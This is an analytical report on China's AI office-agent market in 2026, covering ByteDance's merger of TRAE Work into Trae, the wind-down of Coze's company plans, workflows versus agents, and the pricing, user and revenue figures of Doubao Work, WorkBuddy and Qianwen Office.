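The editor updated automatically, but TRAE Work users had to install the new version from a prompt in the app and then transfer their data. Chats, account data and credits carried over in full, according to 凤凰网's *字节TraeWork与TraeCode合并，打造全链路开发平台* (2026). Trae's notice, which TechNode summarises, also covers local data and gives 23 October as the closing date for the separate TRAE Work service.

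Users had two weeks' notice, but ByteDance was still releasing the new version in batches, so some may have had only a few days to move. The notice is on Trae's Chinese help site, and TechNode's summary does not mention the international service. Trae had promoted TRAE Work on its international site as a "new standalone app".

Some programmers disliked the change. One complained on Trae's forum that the program now opened in Agent mode, so he had to switch to the editor and select his project again each time. He asked for a setting for people who only want to write code (新立场, 2026, *实测新版TRAE*).

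### Why Trae kept its office functions

According to press reports, the August plan was to combine TRAE Work's functions with Doubao's and keep the editor as a programming product, which would have narrowed Trae. However, Trae kept its tools for documents, slides and data, and ByteDance now offers two agents that do much of the same work. No report of the October merger quotes an explanation from ByteDance.

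The two steps may be compatible. ByteDance could have copied TRAE Work's technology into Doubao Work while leaving it in Trae, and the testers at 光子星球 credited the Trae team with Doubao Work's ability to operate a computer. At a Feishu and Doubao Work event, chief executive Liang Rubo gave a general reason for the reorganisation, saying that once agents are good enough to use, the model, the agent and the place where people work together need to fit more closely. This is a reason to connect Doubao with Feishu, but it doesn't explain why a coding program has a second office agent.

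A better reason is that software projects include a lot of office work. Trae gives the example of a sign-up website for an event, which requires someone to settle the registration rules, design the form, write and test the code, and prepare the instructions. With two programs, the rules might be in one and the code in the other, and the developer had to work out where she had stopped.

For a small job, though, Trae had no clear advantage. 新立场 gave both products 12 invented pieces of employee feedback and asked for an offline page to manage them, with review notes and a record of checks. In a second round, it asked for changes, including a filter for overdue items.

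| | Doubao Work | Trae |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3 min 45 s | 19 min 25 s |
| Changes | 4 min | 18 min 5 s |
| Tested its own page in a browser? | No | Yes |
| Passed the testers' checks? | Yes | Yes |

Trae took almost five times as long as Doubao Work in total. Its browser test found a missing overdue label, which Trae fixed, but Doubao Work's page passed the same checks without such a test. The job was too small to show when a code editor is useful. A page that a department used every day would need accounts, live data and repeated repairs, and a developer would want to read the code.

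Trae can also read and edit Feishu documents with the user's permission, so a developer can read a specification there and record her progress. But there is no public evidence that Trae and Doubao Work share task histories or project files, so someone who plans a tool in Doubao Work and hands it to a developer in Trae may have to explain the plan again. In a Feishu group chat, only the person who created Trae's assistant can give it tasks, while a whole team can use an AI coworker.

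DoNews relays a report that Shi Yang, who had run Trae, left before the October holiday to start an AI office company, valued at about $200 million, with another former ByteDance manager. The report relies on one unnamed source.

### The Coze notice of 29 October

The Coze notice covers particular subscriptions:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | Coze stops selling its standard and flagship company plans to new customers |
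| 31 December 2026 | Three old plans sold through Volcano Engine close: advanced personal, team and company |
| 31 December 2027 | The current company plans close; no purchase, renewal or extra seat can run beyond this date |

These terms come from the fullest account of the notice, 南方都市报's *字节AI应用“扣子”将全面下线* (2026). Its headline wrongly states that Coze will close completely. Only the company plans are closing, according to 运营派's *字节AI开发平台“扣子”企业版下架* (2026). 每日经济新闻 reports that the Coze team described the November step as a pause in sales while it plans new products and subscriptions for companies. The team has not given a date or a price for them.

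**Refunds.** Customers on the three old plans are automatically refunded for any unused time after 31 December 2026, as credit in their Volcano Engine accounts. 钛媒体 mentions automatic refunds without limiting them to the old plans, but 南方都市报 reports them only for those plans. Customers on current company plans should seldom need a refund, because new terms have to end by the closing date.

Coze promised a later notice on how customers can export and back up their chats, agent memory, files, programming projects and workflows. The export format matters because customers would have only a record of their workflows if they couldn't run them elsewhere.

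The published terms include one old personal plan but do not mention the free version or the current personal plans, so there is no announced closing date for these and no promise to keep them.

The terms do not mention the open-source Coze Studio either. ByteDance released it under the Apache 2.0 licence (煜道AI, 2025, *企业级 AI Agent 实战*), which lets companies keep using and changing the code they have even if ByteDance stops updating it. However, the open version lacks some of the paid service's functions.

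**The service abroad.** The reported terms set no closing date for Coze's international service.

Tencent gave users of Yuanqi (元器), its own tool for building agents without code, about a month's notice before closing it on 9 November. They can export their data until 9 January 2027, but those who move to Tencent's company platform have to rewrite prompts, set up their tools again and reconnect their WeChat accounts, according to 凤凰网's *一年卖了5000万，第一批明星AI产品还是下线了* (2026). Coze's current company customers have much longer, at 14 months, but customers on the old plans have only two, and their notice at first included no export instructions.

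### Did existing users keep their rights?

On 24 August ByteDance said the merger would not affect existing users' rights, 华尔街见闻 reported. The Coze notice came 66 days later and gave product integration as its reason, so it is fair to judge ByteDance's statement by what the notice did to users' rights.

The statement has held so far for companies on current plans. They keep their functions and customer support until their contracts end, and they can renew for terms that end by December 2027. Customers whose old plans run into 2027 get their money back but lose months of service they had already bought, so the statement has not held for them. TRAE Work users kept their chats and credits but lost the separate app.

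The timing looks worse because the price of the standard company plan rose in July from 498 to 980 yuan a month. DoNews reports that the team linked the new price to the cost of added features. A company that subscribed at the start of August 2026 and stays until the end of 2027 will pay 16,660 yuan over 17 months. If it also builds ten workflows, and each takes an employee two eight-hour days to set up and test, that work costs another 16,000 yuan at 100 yuan an hour. A subscription refund would not cover that work, so for such a customer the export terms matter about as much as the plan itself.

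No published source shows that ByteDance had already decided on the closure when it raised the price. But a promise about "rights" covers only what a customer has already bought, and a company that builds its routines on a platform also relies on being able to renew it.

### A market leader with small sales

Coze led the Chinese market for agent-building platforms in the public cloud in 2025, but its sales were small. IDC put the whole market at about 250 million yuan, so Coze's 19.3 per cent share was about 48 million yuan, or $7 million. At the rate ByteDance reported in July 2026, its language-model business takes in that much in about 16 hours. IDC's figure leaves out what Coze's customers paid for models, so Coze was worth somewhat more to ByteDance than its own sales.

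Companies spent seven times as much, 1.75 billion yuan, on platforms installed on private systems. ByteDance led there too, as Volcano Engine's HiAgent took 17.8 per cent of that spending, or roughly 312 million yuan, more than six times Coze's sales. 凤凰网 compares the two businesses to renting out a flat and renovating one. The first is a standard product with a monthly fee, while the second is a project worth millions of yuan that the supplier adapts to one customer.

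钛媒体 adds that Coze's company plans had begun to compete with Doubao Work, and that customers might not have known which to buy. This overlap and the low sales are enough to explain the closure without the stronger claim that nobody needs workflows any more.

### The argument that models have replaced workflows

DoNews makes that claim most directly, treating the hand-drawn workflow as a stopgap for weak models. Its example is checking a company's revenue figures. The builder of a workflow has to decide beforehand what to do if two figures disagree, whereas an agent can open the financial report, notice that one figure includes a subsidiary, and look for the matching number.

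The Coze team was moving away from the canvas months before it joined Doubao. In December 2025 it turned its development platform into a tool that uses AI to write applications as code. Version 2.5, in April 2026, emphasised agents that run for a long time on their own, and version 3.0, in May, groups of people and agents working together. OpenAI also announced the end of Agent Builder, its visual tool for assembling agents, not long after releasing it, according to 钛媒体.

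For occasional work, agents take less time overall than workflows. Suppose a workflow takes eight hours to build and each run then needs five minutes of checking, while an agent needs no building but 20 minutes of instruction and checking each time. The workflow saves 15 minutes a run, so it takes 32 runs to recover the time spent building it. That is more than seven months for a weekly report, and a workflow built for a one-off question never recovers the time. If a better model cuts the agent's 20 minutes to ten, the workflow needs 96 runs, or almost two years of weekly reports.

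But a better model can also build the workflow. If it writes and tests the steps in an hour of the employee's time, the workflow makes up that hour after 12 runs, even compared with the improved agent. Stronger models reduce the need to set the steps in advance, but they also make doing so quicker. People who argue that models replace workflows usually consider only the first effect. Which effect is larger depends on the job.

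The wave of closures is also weaker evidence than it looks. 凤凰网 lists Doubao's user-made agents among the products that disappeared in 2026, but links that closure to new Chinese rules on AI that imitates people, which took effect on 15 July. Some customers still pay for such platforms. Dify, an open-source competitor to Coze, raised $30 million in 2026 and sells subscriptions to companies that want to keep their data on their own machines. IDC's figures for private systems also support this, though they describe 2025, before most of the current office agents existed.

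### When the steps have to be the same every time

Some processes need fixed steps however good the model is. Suppose a company makes 2,000 large payments a year and requires a second person to approve each one. An agent that follows this rule 99.5 per cent of the time will let about ten payments through with only one approval. Ordinary code that checks the amount and waits for the second approval will let no large payment through with only one, unless the code is wrong or somebody bypasses it.

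The workflow is also easier to audit. An auditor can read the rule, try a few payments on either side of the limit, and confirm that nobody has changed the rule since. She has to check what the agent did in each case, because it may not behave today as it did last month. If she samples 100 of the 2,000 payments, she has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the ten bad ones. She can use the agent's log to reconstruct a payment she already suspects, but not to predict what the agent will do with the next one.

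Repeatability also matters for ordinary reports. In 雷峰网's September test, the three agents' sales totals differed mainly because they treated one large order differently. A fixed rule for unusual orders would have given the same total each week. A wrong rule would have made every report wrong, but a manager can find and correct one bad rule more easily than a decision that changes from run to run.

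A workflow with fixed steps can still be unpredictable if a model makes one of the decisions, such as whether a complaint is serious. Limits and approvals can stay in code. For example, a company could have an agent read invoices and propose payments, while the payment system blocks any large transfer without two approvals.

ByteDance has added some of this structure to its agents. 新立场 reports that on 23 September Doubao Work gained a plan mode, in which the user reviews and changes the steps before the agent starts, and a goal mode, in which the user sets conditions that the agent checks before it delivers the result. Both make a single task easier to control. An approved plan is still weaker than a workflow, because the agent may write a different plan for the same task next week.

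The need for fixed steps is likely to outlast Coze's company plans, but they don't require a drag-and-drop canvas. A company can keep them in ordinary code, in its payment system or in a self-hosted copy of Coze Studio. Rewriting them as a skill for Doubao Work is the easiest option but the riskiest for strict processes, because a skill is text that the model may not follow exactly. A Coze customer who has to move should save last month's inputs and results now, run the replacement on the same inputs, and check every difference before switching off the old workflow.

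## September to December 2026: prices, users and revenue

On the evening of 18 November 2026, ByteDance and Tencent each announced daily user numbers and revenue for their office agents. Neither company had published its agent's revenue before. The figures are hard to compare directly because the companies counted different customers over different periods. Alibaba leads one of the independent rankings.

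### Personal plans and paid usage

ByteDance and Tencent both sell personal subscriptions at three monthly prices, as 光锥智能 reports:

| | Cheapest plan | Middle plan | Most expensive plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Work | 68 yuan | 200 yuan | 500 yuan |
| WorkBuddy | 99 yuan | 199 yuan | 999 yuan |

ByteDance kept the prices it charged for Doubao's professional edition before the launch. Its cheapest plan costs almost a third less than Tencent's, but the prices alone don't show which is the better deal, because each plan comes with an allowance of points or credits, and a task can use far more of it with one model than with another. With Doubao 2.1 Pro, the 68-yuan plan's allowance lasts all month for someone who makes one rocket animation a week, but it runs out after a week for someone who makes one a day, who then has to buy more. Alibaba's Qianwen Office also combines a subscription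 with credits.

Charging for usage lets a company earn much more from its heaviest users. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that some people spend up to 40,000 yuan a month on tokens in WorkBuddy, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). A customer who spends that much brings in as much revenue as 404 subscribers on the cheapest plan. Tencent did not say how many such customers it has, so a few of them could account for a large part of WorkBuddy's sales.

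Lau compared this with China's online games. Games that needed a connection to the maker's servers were hard to pirate, and selling virtual items let keen players spend far more than a subscription would have cost. Piracy had also held back business software in China, and Lau thinks AI services avoid this because they too depend on the supplier's servers. The comparison is weaker for profit, because a game company can sell another virtual item at almost no cost, while Tencent needs computing power for every token a customer buys. An employer that spends 40,000 yuan a month also has a good reason to look for a cheaper model.

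### How companies buy

About half of the companies that pay for office agents buy a number of seats and then pay for any usage above the included allowance, according to a 2026 white paper by the research firm iiMedia, cited in 第一财经's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026). Doubao Work's business customers buy a team or company subscription and can add packs of AI usage. Tencent's office suite has one account and one pool of credits for WorkBuddy, Tencent Docs, Tencent Meeting and other programs.

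A shared pool of credits suits a company whose employees use the agent unevenly. Suppose ten employees have 2,000 credits each, and in one month an analyst needs 9,000 while each of the others needs 1,000. With separate allowances, the company has to buy 7,000 more for the analyst. With a pool of 20,000, it already has the 18,000 the team needs. But one person's long tasks can use up everyone's credits, so the administrator needs to set limits.

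The two products also reach employers by different routes. An industry source told 第一财经 that people start using WorkBuddy on their own and their employers notice later, while Doubao Work and Qianwen Office enter companies through business software the companies already have. ByteDance also promotes Doubao Work to individuals by displaying the "work" button prominently in Doubao's desktop program and showing office tasks in videos on Douyin.

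Tencent has sold WorkBuddy's company edition since June. 广州日报's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026) reports that 60 of China's 100 largest companies were customers by November, and IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reports that half of the largest 500 were too. But a bank with 50,000 employees counts as a customer even if only one department uses the agent.

More than 1,200 employees at the paper company 中顺洁柔 (C&S Paper) use WorkBuddy. IT168 reports that the company can save over 4 million yuan a year in IT spending because departments now do their own analysis. At the list price of 198 yuan per person per month, 1,200 seats would cost about 2.85 million yuan a year, or roughly 70 per cent of that saving, before any charges for extra usage. A customer of this size probably gets a discount, but the purchase clearly pays off only if it also saves employees' time.

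### The figures of 18 November

ByteDance published its figures on a poster, which 凤凰网科技 reproduces. Tencent gave its user and token figures in its third-quarter results announcement, and Lau added the revenue figure on the analyst call that evening.

| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | More than 8 million | More than 10 million |
| Revenue at a yearly rate | More than 2 billion yuan | More than $500 million (about 3.36 billion yuan) |
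| Customers in the revenue figure | Companies only | Companies and individuals |
| Tokens a day | Not disclosed | More than 100 trillion |

Lau said that WorkBuddy's revenue was more than twice that of Tencent Meeting, which Tencent launched seven years earlier, and that WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was over five times its second-quarter revenue. At the November rate, WorkBuddy would bring in about 840 million yuan a quarter, only 0.4 per cent of Tencent's third-quarter revenue of 207.3 billion yuan.

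财新's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026) judges that Tencent is ahead on users but that Doubao Work is better at earning money. The published figures neither prove nor refute the claim about earnings. WorkBuddy's annual revenue is about 336 yuan per daily user, compared with 250 yuan for Doubao Work, excluding personal plans. To match WorkBuddy's average, ByteDance would need roughly another 680 million yuan a year from individuals, or about 840,000 subscribers at 68 yuan a month. That would require one in ten daily users to subscribe, which is possible but not obvious for a product that was 12 weeks old.

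### What annualising one week can hide

Tencent calculated WorkBuddy's yearly rate of $500 million by multiplying the product's income from the latest seven days by about 52, so WorkBuddy took in about $9.6 million, or 64.5 million yuan, that week. 第一财经 notes that a month is normally the shortest reasonable period for such a calculation and that a quarter is more stable.

The week was also unusual. 卫夕指北 points out that a period of free use ended on 15 November, three days before the call, and that Tencent had released its Hy4 model earlier in the month. Suppose 100,000 people who had used WorkBuddy for free all bought the 99-yuan monthly plan that week, paying 9.9 million yuan in total. If Tencent counts a payment in full when it arrives, the annualised figure would count their monthly fee 52 times instead of 12. That would add 515 million yuan, although those people would pay only 119 million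 over a whole year.

This doesn't matter in an ordinary week, because subscribers start on different days and only about a quarter of them pay in any one week. It also doesn't matter if Tencent spreads each fee over the month it covers.

There is also a fair argument for using a short period, because a monthly average for a product growing this fast is already out of date when the company publishes it. If revenue grew fivefold from one quarter to the next at a steady pace, it grew by about 13 per cent a week. The average of the last four weeks would then be 16 per cent below the latest week, and annualising it would give about $420 million. WorkBuddy's actual revenue for the quarter would settle the question, but Tencent gave only the multiple.

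Lau described the sum as gross revenue, which counts everything customers pay, including money Tencent passes on to the developers of outside models. He said WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of almost all open-weight Chinese models. Tencent can run some of these models on its own machines and pay for access to others, but it has not disclosed how much goes to their developers.

### Ten million tokens per person

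Dividing 100 trillion tokens by 10 million users gives 10 million tokens per person per day. A single long agent task can use that many, because the model rereads the whole record each round. In the earlier example, where the record grows by 2,000 tokens a round, the model has read 10.1 million tokens after 100 rounds.

Usage also varies widely around the average. If one user in ten runs long tasks that take 90 million tokens a day, the other nine use only about 1.1 million each.

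Tencent believes that its token count makes WorkBuddy China's largest AI application. The count is large even compared with that of all ByteDance's Doubao models together, which had passed 180 trillion tokens a day by the middle of the year. But tokens measure computation, not the finished tasks that customers pay for. If Tencent improved WorkBuddy so that it needed 50 rounds instead of 100, the same job would take about 2.6 million tokens, and WorkBuddy's token count would fall sharply even though it served its users better.

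### How much of ByteDance's 2 billion yuan is new

*豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026) reports the 2 billion yuan as ARR from company customers. At WorkBuddy's company price of 198 yuan a month, that would pay for about 840,000 seats. ByteDance would have had to sell nearly 10,000 seats a day to reach that number from zero in the 85 days since the launch.

Both 光锥智能 and 第一财经 think Doubao Work's quick sales owe much to Feishu's customers. Feishu's annual recurring revenue had already exceeded 3 billion yuan in 2025. ByteDance had also brought two existing products, Feishu's agent Aily and the company edition of Doubao, under the Doubao Work name.

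The 2 billion yuan may therefore contain three kinds of income. Take three companies that each pay 100,000 yuan a year for an AI package:

- **A new customer** that had never used Feishu signs up in October. ByteDance's total income rises by 100,000 yuan.
- **An existing Feishu customer** adds Doubao Work in October. Income also rises by 100,000 yuan, though Feishu's staff had won the customer years before.
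- **A company that bought Feishu's AI package in May** keeps it under the new name. If ByteDance now counts this contract under Doubao Work, the product's ARR rises by 100,000 yuan and the company's total income doesn't change.

Some contracts of the third kind probably exist, because more than 90 per cent of new Feishu customers were already buying Feishu's AI products by the summer, before Doubao Work was on sale. If such contracts make up a quarter of the ARR, the launch added 1.5 billion yuan, and if they make up half, 1 billion. Either would be fast growth for a new product.

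ByteDance could show how much of the revenue was new by publishing the combined ARR of Feishu and Doubao Work for July and November. If the total rose by about 2 billion yuan, nearly all the revenue was new. A smaller increase would suggest that ByteDance had moved part of it from one product to the other.

### Why the rankings differ

WorkBuddy also leads Doubao Work in independent counts, by more than in the companies' own figures. *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (界面新闻, 2026) reports QuestMobile's October count of monthly users across all devices, which puts Qianwen Office first. Analysys counted visits on desktop computers in September, and 光锥智能 gives its figures for two of the products.

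| Measure (millions) | Qianwen Office | WorkBuddy | Doubao Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, all devices, October (QuestMobile) | 46.7 | 36.7 | 19.3 |
| Desktop visits, September (Analysys) | – | 85.3 | 30.4 |
| Daily users, November (the companies) | – | More than 10 | More than 8 |

Products can rank differently by monthly users than by visits. If 40 million people open one agent once a month, and 10 million open another once on each of 20 working days, the first has four times as many monthly users, but the second has 200 million visits compared with 40 million. Qianwen Office could lead in monthly users because Alibaba can show it to many people through DingTalk and its other apps, even if WorkBuddy has more regular users.

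A survey by Analysys fits this explanation. Of the 1,200 office-agent users surveyed, 55 per cent had used WorkBuddy in the previous three months, more than had used Qianwen Office or Doubao Work. Of those who named WorkBuddy as their main office agent, 92 per cent used it frequently, compared with 88 per cent for Qianwen Office. These high percentages are unsurprising, because people seldom call something their main office agent if they rarely open it.

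Which devices are counted makes an even larger difference. In an earlier QuestMobile count, WorkBuddy had 32.4 million monthly users on three platforms and Doubao Work had 2 million, but that count covered Doubao Work only on PCs. Doubao Work is also available in the Doubao phone app, and the October count across all devices put it at 19.3 million. Most of those users were on phones, unless the PC audience grew several times over within weeks.

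Someone who asks for a packing list in Doubao's task area may count as a user of an office agent, but her employer is unlikely to become a customer as a result.

Desktop visits are also well below the daily user figures. In September, WorkBuddy had 85.3 million visits, or about 2.8 million a day, and Doubao Work had 30.4 million, or about 1 million a day. Two months later, the companies reported 10 million and 8 million daily users respectively. Rapid growth explains part of the gap, since September was Doubao Work's first full month and QuestMobile's total for all office agents rose 84.4 per cent between July and October, to 193 million. Phone use presumably explains much of the rest, and the gap is wider for Doubao Work, which is backed by a very popular phone app.

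WorkBuddy was therefore clearly ahead of Doubao Work on all of these measures, with figures ranging from a quarter higher to nearly three times as high. The desktop figures are the best guide to who uses the agents for long office tasks, and the daily figures are the best guide to how many people each company can reach. Qianwen Office's first place shows that it has a wide audience, but there are no comparable daily figures to show how much of that audience uses the agent for regular work.

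### Whether customers stay

ARR assumes that every customer keeps paying for a year. If customers leave and nobody replaces them, a business with a yearly rate of $500 million earns considerably less:

| Customers who stay each month | Customers left after a year | Income over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 69% | $425 million |
| 95% | 54% | $383 million |
| 90% | 28% | $299 million |

New customers can more than make up for these losses, as they evidently did in the autumn, but a company that has to replace half its customers every year spends a lot on advertising.

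IT168 reports that WorkBuddy's retention and its share of paying users were both high and rising, but gives no percentages. Renewal rates for annual contracts aren't available yet, because the first companies to buy a year of WorkBuddy's company edition will decide whether to renew in June 2027, and the first Doubao Work customers in late August 2027. 光锥智能 names retention, renewals and gross margin as the results to watch, because free offers and traffic from other apps can temporarily raise the number of daily users.

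In November, ByteDance added a function that imports a user's chats and memory from products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. This makes Doubao Work easier to try for people who have spent months with another agent. If competitors offer the same function, those people can leave just as easily, and price and the quality of the work will matter more.

### Whether the income covers the computing

In August, 华尔街见闻 reported that WorkBuddy's gross margin on paying users was close to Tencent Cloud's overall margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs such as computing. The figure was encouraging, but it excludes users who don't pay.

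The token figures suggest that they account for a minority of the use. At the November rate, WorkBuddy takes in about 9.2 million yuan a day, which is 0.09 yuan per million tokens when spread over 100 trillion tokens. Volcano Engine charges developers 1.2 yuan per million tokens for text that Doubao 2.1 Pro has read before and 6 yuan for new text. Tencent's costs are lower than a competitor's prices, and many WorkBuddy tasks run on cheaper models. Even so, income this low means a great deal of the use must be free or run on models that cost very little.

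Tencent has reduced the cost with Hy4 flash, a small model it released on 16 November. By its own measurements, a task on Hy4 flash costs one twentieth as much as on Hy4. Suppose a free user runs 20 tasks a month, each of which would cost Tencent 1 yuan on Hy4. The month's tasks would cost 20 yuan on Hy4 but 1 yuan on Hy4 flash. If one in 50 such users later takes the 99-yuan monthly plan, Tencent spends 50 yuan on free tasks for each subscriber it gains, compared with 1,000 yuan on Hy4.

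Tencent's new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, the difference between its adjusted operating profit with them (68.1 billion) and without them (83.3 billion). The products are the Hy models, Yuanbao, CodeBuddy, WorkBuddy and the WeChat assistant Xiaowei (小微). They lost 8.8 billion in the first quarter and, by 卫夕指北's calculation, 10.5 billion in the second.

Most of the third-quarter loss came from research and development. 卫夕指北 calculates that the new products fell only about 2 billion yuan short of covering their direct costs. This shortfall is a better sign for WorkBuddy than the full loss, since Tencent would train its models anyway for WeChat, advertising and cloud customers. Tencent does not publish WorkBuddy's share of the loss or the shortfall.

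Both companies can also accept thin margins on the agent if it brings in cloud customers. Tencent's cloud revenue grew by 35 per cent year on year in the third quarter, and the company named WorkBuddy as one cause. But Tencent has to build the capacity first, and its capital spending rose from 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 81.4 billion a year later. It went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash in June to 13.7 billion of net debt in September. Lau expects equipment to become much cheaper by 2028, after two expensive years.

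The supply of computing power is another difficulty. On 16 November the US Commerce Department published a rule that requires a licence for overseas data centres to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Lau said the rule would delay Tencent's next model. Tencent says it can already run finished models efficiently on a small number of Chinese chips, so the rule should affect office agents less at first.

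ByteDance is not listed and has published no comparable accounts for Doubao Work. A single unnamed industry source told 光锥智能 that Doubao used to spend 100 million yuan a day on computing alone. If so, Doubao Work's ARR would cover 20 days of that spending. The estimate is a poor measure of the office agent's costs because it covers all of Doubao, most of whose users never pay, but it does show why ByteDance wants companies as paying customers.

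### How many firms use agents in core work

光锥智能 contrasts the companies' announcements with surveys by the research firms IDC and Gartner. In IDC's 2026 survey, 18 per cent of Chinese companies had made agents part of their core business processes. In Gartner's survey of chief information officers, 17 per cent of companies had deployed AI agents in 2025. Gartner also found that more than 70 per cent of AI projects never reached regular use.

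The Gartner figures are already out of date for this market because they describe the year before WorkBuddy, Qianwen Office and Doubao Work existed. IDC's survey is more useful, but its title suggests that it covered companies that already use agents. If it did, the share among all Chinese companies is lower than 18 per cent.

These results are consistent with Tencent's claim that half of the 500 largest companies are customers. Those are 250 firms out of millions, and a firm can buy an agent for reports and slides without letting it handle orders, payments or production. iiMedia also finds that most use of office agents is still personal, although more companies are deploying them.

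Core work is also harder to hand over to an agent, because a factory may run short if the agent books the wrong quantity of milk, whereas somebody can correct a bad slide before the meeting. Adopt A Cow and Hengan have both given AI coworkers such jobs, but the AI coworkers follow fixed rules, and people confirm plans or take over difficult cases.

Smaller firms will be a harder test than the largest 500. A company with 20 employees would pay 47,520 yuan a year for WorkBuddy at the list price, and it may have nobody to connect the agent to its order system or check the permissions. 光锥智能 argues that such firms watch expenses more closely than large ones, so their renewals would be better evidence that the agents are worth the money.
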